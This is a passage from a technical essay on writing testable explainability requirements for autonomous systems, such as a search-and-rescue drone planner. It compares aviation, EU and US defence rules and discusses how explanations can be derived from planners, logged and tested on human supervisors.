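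In November 2025, EASA proposed turning its work on trustworthy AI into detailed specifications, with guidance and acceptable means of compliance. An acceptable means of compliance is a method the regulator has accepted in advance for meeting a rule, though a company may propose another. EASA presents the proposal, NPA 2025-07, as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, it covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that teams with them (Level 2), and was open for comment for three months. The planner, which proposes routes for a person to approve, looks like Level 1. Drones that fly those routes autonomously may need a higher classification.

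The 2025 proposal is a general framework. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. The amount of evidence required would depend on how much authority the AI has and how badly a failure could affect safety. EASA expects the rules to affect makers of unmanned aircraft, among others. For now, the proposal doesn't bind drone makers, but they can use the guidance to prepare.

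In a 2026 paper, EASA says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It also says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs a workable role, with training, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover from a failure. Tate's definition of trustworthiness includes a similar requirement.

### The US directive on weapon systems

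The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* has a narrower scope and addresses the interface more directly. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it wouldn't cover the unarmed search drones. It binds the department's own organisations and affects manufacturers through what those organisations buy.

The 2023 version requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that clearly shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The stated aim is for operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. Of the trust-supporting features in the drone example, a display of intentions comes closest to these requirements,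 which don't include a what-if query or a "why" function.

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* called for "traceable" feedback, which the current 2023 version changes to "transparent" feedback. The 2023 version also adds a clause in the same passage calling for technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and "explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, links this clause to the spread of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

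Because of the word "by", the clause calls for technology that the relevant people can explain, which is different from technology that explains itself to an operator. A system might satisfy the clause if an engineer can reconstruct its decision from the logs a week later, even though that would not have helped the operator who had to make a decision at the time.

A US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons requires developers to show, through verification, validation and testing under realistic conditions, that a weapon's performance, reliability, effectiveness and suitability are appropriate. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive sets no pass mark for the interface, but the department's separate test guidebooks cover trials with operators in more detail.

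### The requirements side by side

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, is useful in this comparison mainly as a source of methods. According to ISO's summary, it describes approaches that can meet the explainability objectives that different people, including end users, have for AI systems (ISO, 2025). As a technical specification, it is less settled than a full international standard, and it is not binding by itself.

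| Instrument | Feature named | Audience | Measurable threshold | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001, user levels 3 and 4 | "Why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if...?" functions | Users | The function is present or absent | A demonstration that it is present |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Output that deployers can interpret, and instructions for use | Deployers | None | Technical documentation and conformity assessment |
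| AI Act, Article 14 | Means to understand, override and stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias | People who oversee the system | None | Technical documentation and conformity assessment |
| EASA guidance | Explanations with suitable detail and timing, and an indication of confidence | Operators, with separate objectives for engineers and investigators | None in general; the applicant proposes its own | The applicant's case that it meets each objective |
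| Directive 3000.09 | Understandable interface, status feedback, and procedures for switching functions on and off | Trained operators | None for the interface | Verification, validation and performance under realistic conditions |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Methods for explaining AI systems, with no single required feature in the summary | Industry, academia, policy makers and end users | None in the summary | None in the summary |

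Nothing in the threshold column measures whether operators make better decisions. Suppose one version of the drone software gives explanations that help the supervisor refuse wrong proposals, while another version's explanations lead her to accept every one. An IEEE assessor would give both versions the same level if each has a working "why" function.

Winfield and colleagues recognise the danger, citing a 2020 experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. They also report that the drafters sometimes struggled to foresee what a group would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure it. A "why" function that meets an investigator's needs may not suit a supervisor who has only 20 seconds to use it.

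The AI Act leaves a similar gap. A provider might respond to the clause on automation bias with a warning in the manual and an hour of training. The supervisor could then describe the bias and still accept bad proposals. Directive 3000.09 comes closer to a test of effect, because a realistic trial can include operators making real choices. But if the weapon performs well overall, the result doesn't show that the interface helped, because good sensors might have made up for a confusing screen.

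The thresholds are missing for understandable reasons. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) found that engineers have fairly mature methods for verifying that a system functions correctly, but lack standards and measures for many other qualities that make it trustworthy. A single threshold would also not suit everything that IEEE 7001 or the AI Act covers. For example, an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read may be acceptable for a route change but useless in an emergency.

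It makes sense for regulators to let each project set its own thresholds, as EASA does. But a drone team that only works through the clauses may never watch a supervisor use the feature, so it needs to add its own measure, such as the share of wrong proposals that supervisors reject with and without the explanation.

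## Writing requirements that can be tested

Once a team has chosen a feature, it has to tell the developers what to build and the testers what to check. The requirement "The system shall be explainable" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify who has to understand what. One tester might accept a 200-page manual, while another might insist that a newcomer be able to follow every turn a drone makes, and both readings would fit the requirement.

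Software engineers usually class explainability as a *non-functional requirement*, which concerns how well a system does its job rather than which jobs it does. According to *Explainability as a non-functional requirement* (Chazette and Schneider, 2020), such requirements cause trouble because people disagree about whether a given solution meets them, the answer varies with the person and the context, and meeting one requirement can help or harm another. In the paper's survey of 107 users of everyday software, people expected explanations to make software easier to use, but also to clutter the screen and take time to read. The respondents all lived in Brazil or Germany and were mostly confident with technology, so the survey is weak evidence of how many drone supervisors would agree. The supervisor still faces this conflict, because she has to look away from her four drones to read each answer.

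Chazette and Schneider recommend breaking explainability down into more specific requirements. Here, an *explainability requirement* states what a system must enable a particular group of people to understand, in which situation, and how a tester can tell whether it has succeeded.

### The missing parts

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four published definitions of an explanation. The most useful for writing requirements comes from *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, information explains an aspect *Y* of a matter *X* to a target group *G* in a context *C* if any representative of *G* who processes the information in *C* comes to understand that aspect of *X*. A system is explainable if some means exists of producing such explanations.

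The letters work as blanks for the team to fill in:

- **About what (*X* and *Y*):** the proposal to move Drone 2, and specifically what refusing it would cost
- **To whom (*G*):** search supervisors who have completed the standard training
- **In which situation (*C*):** a live search with four drones in the air

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) likewise treats a whole system as explainable only to a particular group and in a particular respect. The explanation can come from the system itself, another system or a human expert. A drone maker with a telephone helpline could therefore claim that its drones are explainable, unless the requirement states that the explanation must appear at the ground station.

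Taken literally, the word "any" in the definition means that an answer isn't an explanation if even one supervisor misreads it. Testing a sample of people can't show that everyone in the group would understand, so a requirement needs to state what proportion must understand, such as nine supervisors in ten.

The definition doesn't cover how quickly a system must explain itself. Leue and colleagues add a requirement that a system should be able to explain an event before, during or after it happens, but they don't set a time limit. The limit has to come from the time available for the decision. If the planner proposes at 14:25 that Drone 2 enter the ravine at 14:30, the supervisor has five minutes to ask for an explanation, read it and decide, while also watching three other drones.

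Accuracy is harder to specify in a testable way. Leue and colleagues want every explanation to follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, but they concede that models of the context are always idealised. For example, engineers can exactly model the rule that sends a drone home at a wind limit, but not the wind itself. A what-if answer that depends on the weather will sometimes be wrong, so the requirement has to state how often such answers must be right.

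The buyer and supplier also have to agree on what counts as an adequate check. According to *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), a claim about a model is verifiable if there is a method for comparing it with the model's behaviour and the intended audience accepts that method as adequate. Proof, experiment and computation can all qualify. If the contract doesn't name the method, the supplier may run a thousand simulated flights and then learn that the buyer accepts only real ones.

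The remaining part is the effect on people. Leue and colleagues ask that an explanation be correct and also "measurably help" its audience understand. They include both conditions in the definition of an explanation, which seems a mistake for anyone writing a specification. Because false information can't be an explanation under this definition, a requirement for an "explanation" combines a test of the software with a test of its users, and a failure doesn't show which of the two went wrong, as separate requirements would. The effect they require is also limited to understanding and doesn't include the supervisor's decisions.

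### What happens when engineers try

In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck try to write explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The participants used nine established techniques, three each for collecting, writing and validating requirements, and thought aloud as they worked.

The first problem was that participants understood the word "explanation" differently depending on their jobs. In brainstorming sessions, they drifted towards familiar qualities such as performance and safety. When they wrote the requirements down, they weren't sure how to make them measurable, and their diagrams had no acceptance criteria. At the validation stage, they often discussed whether the requirements were clearly worded and overlooked whether the explanations would help a user understand or decide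 anything.

These are preliminary results from one company. Without a comparison with another elusive quality, such as comfort, they can't show that explainability is unusually hard to specify. But the drift is easy to explain, because a reviewer who has no number to check a requirement against can still check its grammar.

Better drafting tools may save time without solving this problem. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic generation of explainability requirements and software explanations from user reviews*, found no established way to turn users' complaints into structured requirements. The same group then produced a guideline of ten properties and a web tool in which a language model drafts requirements and checks them against the guideline (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026, *From Quality Properties to Practice*). Six requirements engineers worked 23.5 per cent faster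 with the tool. Eighteen software developers rated the quality of these requirements and of ones written by hand, and their ratings showed no significant difference, though a group that small could easily miss a modest one. The developers rated only the text of the requirements, so the study doesn't show whether either kind leads to helpful explanations.

A requirement can also specify a design change that removes the need for an explanation, and Obaidi and colleagues include this option in their tool.

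### Too much detail or too little

People struggle to specify other parts of an autonomous system besides its explanations. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems reports that requirements for hardware, power and communications are manageable, but those for autonomous behaviour often aren't. Its example is a team of systems engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects in its workspace while grasping a tool.

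The team may specify the behaviour so closely that the autonomy designer has nothing left to design. Because the engineers are not specialists in autonomy, their rules are also likely to conflict. For example, "the arm shall not contact objects" rules out "the arm shall grasp the tool", since a tool is an object. They might instead forbid contact only with objects on a reference list, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace, so an arm could knock over an unlisted coffee mug and still meet the specification.

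Alternatively, the team may strike out everything about autonomy below the highest level as "untestable" or "not specific enough". The designer is then left with a statement too general to show what the arm needs to do.

According to the guidebook, the difficulty arises because nobody knows in advance every situation these systems will face, and behaviour that is right in one may be wrong in another. People can usually fill in an instruction's unstated assumptions, but the designer of an autonomous system needs them in writing.

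Requirements for explanations can fail in the same two ways. A drone team might list 40 permitted messages and the condition that triggers each one. Every message would pass its test, but the supervisor would get no answer in a situation the team hadn't foreseen. Or the team might delete "useful" and "easy to understand" as matters of opinion, leaving only "The system shall provide a what-if function." A function that gives false answers could satisfy that requirement, which is roughly what the IEEE standard asks for.

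The Department of Defense advises teams to state what the system should do and leave out how, unless the method is itself a clear requirement. For explanations, whether to specify the method depends on the feature. An answer to "Why the ravine?" has to come from the planner's actual reasons, so the requirement should say that. A what-if answer only has to match what the drones then do, so the supplier can choose how to predict it. The department also advises teams to set measurable goals, ask for the minimum capability needed, specify which decisions the system makes, write down the operating conditions they assume, and involve people who have tested autonomous behaviour.

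Requirements can be written at a workable level of detail between the two extremes, as they were for a real robot arm. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for removing space debris, in which a service vehicle must find a suitable point on an object, grip it there and pull it in without a collision. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the choice of grasp point, collisions, the place of contact and the force, using a restricted form of English with a precise meaning for time. These requirements avoid the conflict in the guidebook's example because they distinguish the right contact from a collision and still let the system choose the grasp point.

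The engineers' monitoring software detected the faults they injected. Some requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. The engineers were also analysing a system that already existed, so the case doesn't show that they could have written the same 20 requirements before anyone designed it.

In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, a roadmap from a workshop in a UK research programme, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) treat explanations as one of ten open problems in specifying autonomous systems. They object that existing frameworks require explanations without defining them or specifying how to construct them, and that most of these frameworks concern AI in general. They want a specification to state an explanation's purpose, audience and content from the start, and to give explainability the same importance as other requirements.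 They also want explainability to cover the whole system, including its sensors, data and users, and not just an opaque AI component.

Abeywickrama and colleagues discuss a loan case that parallels Tate's contrast between operators and regulators. One explanation helps the applicant take corrective action, and another helps the lender show that it complied with the rules. The supervisor, like the applicant, needs an explanation that helps her act. The roadmap leaves formal specifications for later work, so a drone team can use it to find gaps in a requirement but can't copy a finished requirement from it.

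A missing assumption can make a requirement impossible to meet. For example, engineers might specify that a warehouse robot must never hit a wall, then use software to generate a controller from that specification. The software considers the worst case, in which a wall moves and hits the robot, and reports that no controller can comply. Adding the assumption that walls don't move solves the problem. The what-if query needs similar assumptions. The prediction "Drone 2 finishes the ridge at 14:40" can be sound only if the wind stays close to the forecast and nobody gives the drone another order.

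### Four requirements for the what-if query

A team could specify the what-if query as follows, with invented figures throughout.

1. **Questions and speed.** With four drones in the air, the supervisor can ask what happens if a drone keeps its present route, goes to a sector she names, or comes home now. For at least 99 questions in 100, the ground station displays the complete answer within 3 seconds. It responds to any other question by saying that it cannot answer.
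2. **Accuracy.** When the supervisor gives the order she asked about, the predicted and executed routes agree at least 95 per cent of the time, and the test shows this with 95 per cent confidence. Routes agree if the drone stays within 50 metres of the predicted line and reaches each turning point within a minute of the predicted time. A trial doesn't count if the wind differs from the forecast by more than 3 metres per second or if someone gives a new order.
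3. **Comprehension.** After reading an answer for up to 15 seconds, at least nine in ten trained supervisors can say what the drone would do, what the refusal would delay, and which information the prediction leaves out.
4. **Effect.** In a simulated search, supervisors with the query accept at least a quarter fewer wrong proposals than supervisors without it. The share of right proposals they reject rises by no more than 2 percentage points.

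A *traceability table* links each requirement to the reason for it and to the test that checks it. The team can use it to find requirements that may not be worth paying for because they have no stated reason, and requirements that are unfinished because they have no test.

| Requirement | Supervisor's decision | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and speed | Whether to look into a proposal or answer it at once | A script sends permitted and unsupported questions to the ground station while four simulated drones fly, and times the responses. |
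| Accuracy | Whether the search can bear a refusal that leaves the ravine until 15:20 | A tester asks a question, gives the matching order and compares the two routes, in simulation and on a sample of real flights. |
| Comprehension | Whether something she knows, such as the ground team's walk, changes the picture | Supervisors read an answer, the screen goes blank, and they answer factual questions about it. |
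| Effect | Whether to accept or refuse the route change | Supervisors judge comparable sets of right and wrong proposals with and without the query. |

The list of permitted questions keeps testing manageable, because testers can check the accuracy of answers only if the questions are defined. The list limits the kinds of question, but the planner still works out each answer for the current drones, wind and batteries. This avoids the mistake of the 40 fixed messages.

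The accuracy requirement uses the figure of 95 per cent in two ways. One is the share of predictions that must come true. The other is the confidence required of the test, which should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing a query whose true success rate is below the required level. Twenty correct predictions out of twenty wouldn't be enough to give that confidence.

The excluded trials could become a loophole, much like the robot arm's list of objects. If the supplier can keep widening the exclusions, it can remove its bad predictions from the results. The contract should define the exclusions before the trials begin and cap them, for example at one trial in ten. It should also fix the mix of conditions, because a query that is nearly perfect in still air but poor in gusts could pass if most trials took place on calm days.

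The comprehension test uses factual questions because a supervisor can like an answer and still misread it. The question about missing information matters most. A supervisor who doesn't realise that the prediction doesn't cover ground teams may take "No drone searches the ravine until 15:20" to mean that nobody has looked there.

The figure in the effect requirement has to be achievable. Suppose trials without the query show that supervisors accept eight of the planner's ten wrong proposals. Four of those eight come from bad forecasts of wind or battery life, and the query uses the same forecasts, so it can't expose them. In the other four, the supervisor has information the planner lacks but hesitates to act on it, because she can't tell what the consequences of refusing would be. A perfect query could help her refuse those four, which would halve the number of wrong proposals she accepts,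 so a required reduction of 80 per cent would be impossible to meet. A reduction of a quarter, from eight to six, could be met even if she still accepted two of those four.

None of the four requirements includes finding the hiker, because that also depends on the weather, the terrain, the cameras and where the hiker went. A test would need a very large number of searches to separate the query's effect from these other factors.

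### Putting the effect in a contract

The first three requirements could go into a supplier's contract without much argument, though the comprehension test already depends partly on training. The effect requirement is more contentious because the supplier would have to answer for decisions made by people it didn't choose or train.

The argument for also testing a query's influence on decisions is that a query can pass the tests of speed, accuracy and comprehension and still do harm. Suppose the supplier displays "No drone searches the ravine until 15:20" beside a large red countdown. The answer is accurate and arrives on time, and every supervisor understands it, but the countdown may still push a supervisor into accepting a proposal that she had good reason to refuse. The supplier chose the countdown, but if its payment depends only on the other three tests, the supplier has little reason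 to test how the display influences decisions, and the buyer would discover the problem during a search.

There are good arguments on the other side, because the buyer could cause a failure by staffing the ground station with volunteers who have had an hour's briefing, or by giving one person eight drones to supervise. The Department of Defense lists operators' experience, training and proficiency among the things testers have to account for when a person takes part in a system's decisions. Chazette and Schneider's point that people judge such qualities differently also applies, since a query that suits one group of supervisors may not suit another. A supplier facing this risk will probably charge for it or look for a test it can't fail, such as a trial full of wrong proposals so obvious that anyone with the query would spot them.

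Comparing supervisors under fixed conditions answers much of this objection. If those with and without the query have the same background, training and workload, a poor training course doesn't by itself count against the supplier. The contract can specify the course and the number of drones, and an independent tester can choose the proposals and keep them secret from both sides until the trial.

The supplier can still fail the trial because the supervisors are well trained. Suppose they accept only five of the ten wrong proposals without any query. Cutting that by a quarter would mean accepting 3.75, but the query cannot help with the four caused by bad forecasts, so even a perfect query would leave four and miss the target. The contract should therefore declare the trial void if the group without the query accepts fewer than six.

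Chazette and Schneider recommend testing explanations on prototypes with real users. A small trial of this kind before signing would give both sides a realistic idea of the starting rate and how much improvement to promise. For a cheap feature, it may be the only user testing the budget allows.

On balance, the contract should require the effect to be shown in a defined trial, with limited consequences for failure. The supplier might have to redesign the query once at its own expense, and lose the payment for that feature if the second version also fails. The supplier shouldn't be liable for how often supervisors accept wrong proposals in real searches. The buyer chooses the staff, the training and the length of the shifts, so it should remain responsible for that rate and keep measuring it after delivery.

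## Building explanations into the system

A requirement can state what the supervisor must learn from an answer and how quickly, but the supplier still has to decide where the answer comes from. Suppose she asks, "Why the ravine instead of the rest of the ridge?" The software can look up the facts and comparisons that led the planner to propose the ravine, which gives a *derived* explanation. Alternatively, a separate model can infer a likely reason afterwards from the planner's inputs and outputs.

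The two answers may read identically, but only the derived one has a built-in connection to the planner's actual reasons. The supplier has to build that connection early, because the planner must keep its reasons in a form that other software can read.

### Deriving an explanation or generating one afterwards

In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) derive explanations for the decisions of robots that run on behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching set of checks and actions that the robot works through repeatedly, such as "if the wind is above the limit, fly home; otherwise continue the route." On each pass, the software saves a snapshot of the tree and the robot's data. Engineers declare which data each check or action reads and changes. The software uses the tree and these declarations to build a causal model, a map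 of what affects what.

To answer "why A and not B?", the software changes one stored value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether the result is B. If no single change produces B, it changes two values at once, and so on. In one example, a robot ends a memory exercise instead of repeating the sequence for the user. The search finds that the user's frustration score was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. A caregiver can then ask why the score was 0.8, and the software searches the earlier snapshots.

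The search can require a lot of computation. *N* values with *R* alternatives each give C(*N*, *D*) × *R*^*D* ways to change *D* of them at once, where C(*N*, *D*) is the number of ways to choose *D* values from *N*. For 100 values with five alternatives each, there are 500 single changes, 123,750 pairs and about 20 million triples. Love and colleagues report low running times on their simulated trees, helped by the search stopping at the smallest number of changes that gives an answer. Writing the engineers' declarations may take more effort than the computing.

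The declarations are also the typical source of error. Every answer the search returns is correct according to the causal model, but if the model lacks a link, the search can't find reasons that depend on it. Suppose the drone engineers forget to declare that wind affects the battery forecast. The software could then show the supervisor that Drone 4 didn't have enough battery for the ravine, but not that a headwind was the cause.

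An after-the-fact explanation takes less work at the start, because a team can add it to a finished system without changing the planner. If the separate model is a language model, operators can also ask questions in any wording. The typical error in such explanations is a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. Love and colleagues warn that a model fitted to a robot's behaviour may give as the cause something that is merely correlated with it. If the wind rises most afternoons, for example, the model's output might be that Drone 3 turned back because it was past 14:00, when the real cause was the wind. Language models are no safer, since nothing guarantees that their explanations match the tree's logic.

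In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur on a home-assistance robot. They recorded 60 runs covering 20 situations that might call for an explanation, such as an obstacle in the robot's way, and asked three differently worded questions about each run, 180 in total. A single language model that read all the logs found the root cause 73 per cent of the time and included a false statement 28 per cent of the time. The HEXAR system had a separate explainer for each part of the robot, such as navigation or task planning, and ran only the one that fitted the question. It found the root cause 97 per cent of the time and included a false statement 7 per cent of the time.

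In a third version, all the explainers ran and a language model combined their answers. It found the root cause 92 per cent of the time but included false statements 32 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the single model. In one run, the robot couldn't move because it was plugged into its charger. The combined answer gave that reason but also said, falsely, that the robot's plan had wrongly skipped the kitchen. An operator who believed this might waste time trying to fix a correct plan.

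These results support derived explanations less strongly than they seem to, because HEXAR's explainers for planning and navigation are language models. Much of the gain may have come from giving each explainer less input. The clearest evidence for derivation comes from one skill, asking a person for help, which HEXAR explained with a causal model and the single language model had trouble explaining. The language model in all three versions was also small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so a larger one might invent less. The three people who marked the answers were co-authors, though they didn't know which version had produced each answer.

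HEXAR was also faster, averaging 1.73 seconds per answer against 7.86 for the single model, but an average doesn't show how often HEXAR would miss the drone team's 3-second limit for what-if answers.

The drone team should derive its explanations of route proposals from the planner's own computations, since the explanations have to give the planner's actual reasons and the team is writing the planner anyway. After-the-fact explanations make more sense for a component the team has bought and can't change, such as an autopilot, as long as the screen labels them as estimates.

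### Explanations from a tree of goals and plans

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a detailed method for deriving contrastive explanations. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores three kinds of data: information it treats as true (its beliefs), its goals (its desires) and the plans it has adopted (its intentions). The agent has a library of plans, each with a trigger and a condition (*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, 2025). It adopts a plan when an event matches the plan's trigger and its beliefs satisfy the plan's condition.

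A *goal-plan tree* shows how such an agent's goals and actions are related. The main goal is at the top, and actions are at the ends of the branches. The agent has to do everything listed below some goals, sometimes in a fixed order, but chooses only one of the options below others.

In Winikoff's example, the main goal is to get coffee, and the agent can choose from three ways to do it:

- Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, which can be the agent's own or a colleague's.
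- Office coffee is free and decent, but Ann has to be in her office.
- Shop coffee is good but costs money.

Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card is also available, the agent has money, and Ann is out. To explain why the agent fetched its own card, the method goes up the tree from that action and collects three kinds of factor. *Desires* are the goals the action served. *Beliefs* are the conditions that made the action possible and the unmet conditions that ruled out other options. *Valuings* are preferences between available options. The method finds six factors for this action.

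If someone asks instead, "Why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?", the foil (fetching a colleague's card) narrows the explanation. The method finds the lowest goal in the tree that both actions serve, which here is getting a staff card. It drops factors from higher in the tree, because they apply equally to both actions, and keeps the reasons for the choice at that point and the conditions on the action itself.

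| Factor | Kind | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants kitchen coffee. | Desire | No. Either card would serve this goal. |
| A staff card is available. | Belief | No. Kitchen coffee needs this whichever card the agent uses. |
| Ann is not in her office. | Belief | No. This rules out office coffee, not the colleague's card. |
| The agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | Valuing | No. The agent made this choice higher up the tree. |
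| The agent has its own card. | Belief | Yes |
| The agent prefers its own card to a colleague's. | Valuing | Yes |

The filter also drops the conditions for earlier actions. Winikoff reasons that people ask about the first action that surprised them, so they have presumably accepted everything before it. If the question doesn't name a foil, the method finds each action the agent could have started instead at one of its choices, works out the answer for each, and combines the answers. A plain "why" question therefore tends to get a longer answer.

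To measure how much the filter shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 goals and actions, up to five levels, and two to five branches below each goal. These settings came from a published tree with 22 goals and actions. For every action in every tree, Winikoff compared the length of the full explanation with the length of the contrastive one for each possible foil. Once full explanations exceeded ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

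A filter was bound to shorten the explanations, so the useful finding is that their typical length stops growing. That matters for a supervisor with 20 seconds to read. But the test only counted factors and didn't check whether the remaining ones were the ones a person needed. (Winikoff also tried the explanations on people, with mixed results.)

In another of Winikoff's examples, a search-and-rescue drone has agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery is low, so it heads for a charging station. The full explanation includes the low battery. The contrastive explanation gives only the reason the drone moved towards the station instead of charging, which is that it wasn't at the station yet. That is true but useless to a responder who wants to know why the drone isn't coming. The filter removed the low battery from the explanation because the software had chosen the wrong foil. Winikoff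 proposes letting the user name the foil.

The drone team could use a small goal-plan tree for the planner's main choices. For Drone 2, the options at 14:25 might be to finish the ridge, search the ravine or fly home. Route-finding software would calculate the time and battery charge for each. However, a valuing may show only that the planner preferred the ravine, which the supervisor already knows from the proposal. Winikoff notes that engineers can add the effects behind each preference to the tree. The supervisor could then learn from the answer that the ravine has no search on record and the ridge is already 70 per cent covered.

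### What the system has to record

A system can explain a decision only if it stores the reasons when it makes the decision. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes sending all of a robot's information to one central unit. This unit contains a BDI agent that makes the main decisions and an explainer that answers questions about them. The explainer stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from the data, and which plan the agent triggered and why. Other components may exchange data directly, as long as the central unit receives the same data at the same time. If a component works entirely separately from the central unit, its behaviour will be hard to explain.

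Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. On its way to Waypoint B it detects an obstacle, so it goes to Waypoint C. If the operator asks why it went to C instead of B, the explainer can trace the change of plan to the belief that there was an obstacle, and that belief to the sensor reading. They had not yet built the architecture when they wrote the paper, so the example shows that the right data would be available but not that the explanations would be good.

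*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a compact record of each decision, containing the command, the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions that would have changed it. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work that likewise requires an explainable agent to evaluate several candidate solutions and store what it learned about them.

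For the proposal to move Drone 2, the record could look like this:

| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Wind and battery readings, thermal images, drone tracks | Nobody can tell whether an error began in a sensor or in the software. |
| Beliefs | No search of the ravine on record. Ridge 70 per cent covered. | The supervisor can't see that the planner is unaware of the ground team's walk. |
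| Options considered | Send Drone 2 to the ravine, send Drone 4 there, or keep Drone 2 on the ridge. | The software can't tell whether the planner ever considered the foil. |
| Reasons for rejection | Drone 4's battery allows only 6 minutes of searching in the ravine. | The software has to guess the reason afterwards. |
| Software version and settings | Planner version 3.2, wind limit 12 metres per second | A later version may give different reasons for the same decision. |

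The record should include the software version, which is easy to forget because it rarely changes during a search. Suppose the maker raises the wind limit to 15 metres per second a week after Drone 3 turned back in a wind of 14. An investigator who reruns the flight on the new software will find no reason for the drone to have turned back. The record should also include the version of any trained model, since retraining can change the model's behaviour even if the rest of the program stays the same.

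Rejected options are the hardest item to capture, because planning software often discards poor options early to save time. If the planner rules out Drone 4 in its first check and logs only a final shortlist, the supervisor can't find out why it wasn't chosen. The team could log a reason code each time the planner discards an option. It could also save enough data to rerun the decision exactly, including any random numbers the planner used. The supervisor can get answers faster from the codes during a search, but a rerun can reveal reasons that have no code.

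Reason codes take up little space. If the planner discards 200 routes for each of 100 proposals and logs 2 kilobytes per discarded route, the log comes to 40 megabytes. Thermal video from four drones would take up far more, so the team might keep only the images that led to a belief.

Love and colleagues designed HEXAR to use a robot's existing logs. They recommend continuously logging key events from sensing, decision-making and movement, because engineers can't foresee everything that will need an explanation. They note that the quality of an explanation depends on how much detail the robot makes available.

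### Cognitive instrumentation

The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends a similar approach, which it calls "cognitive instrumentation". Engineers build tools into the system that record its sensor readings, its internal model of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision, in tests and in operation. Analysts then display the data and mark where the system was uncertain. Testers can also change the conditions and watch how the system responds.

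The main purpose of building in explanations is to diagnose errors. The Department of Defense wants testers to be able to distinguish a coding error from a weak algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. For example, Drone 4 might report a person where there is only a warm rock. If the record shows that the camera measured the temperature correctly but the recognition software misidentified the shape, the team needs better training images rather than a new camera.

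According to the guidebook, the instruments complicate testing, are expensive to design and build, and can produce more data than anyone can analyse. They may also fail to make a system understandable, especially its AI components, so a team may still need other explanation tools.

The guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation an "emerging solution" and says that "resources are lacking" for it. Its section on monitoring systems during operation names a specific software tool, but its section on cognitive instrumentation refers readers only to a 2019 paper on explainable AI in general. A buyer should therefore list in the contract the items the system must record, and ask for a demonstration that testers can retrieve them.

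The same record can serve both testers and the supervisor if the software shows her just the two or three facts relevant to her choice.

### When the decision comes from a learned network

If programmers write the planner's options and conditions, the software can log them by name. A neural network that turns camera images directly into a flight path has no named options or conditions to log. Engineers can record every number inside it without finding one that means "the ravine is unsearched". Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between these approaches as a compromise, in which explicit rules and plans are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned systems typically cope better with large problems.

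Giving networks narrow jobs is one way to limit the difficulty. Luckcuck and colleagues use them for tasks such as recognising objects in images and leave the main decisions to the BDI agent. In the drone search, a network could examine the thermal images and output "person, score 0.7", which the planner would store as a belief. The explanation could then accurately trace the proposal to this sighting, but it could not show why the network classified the shape as a person. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator an image of the rover's obstacle. Showing the supervisor the thermal image would likewise let her judge the shape herself.

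Some recent research on self-driving cars gives networks a much larger role, using vision-language-action models that take in camera images and produce both text and a driving path. According to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), some of these models use language to guide a separate driving system, while others generate the language and the plan together. Many recent models output their reasoning as text before they produce the path.

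This text may not be a derived explanation, although it looks like one because the reason comes before the action. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cautions that a path that comes after a piece of reasoning didn't necessarily result from it. The network may have produced both from the same images, without the text influencing the path.

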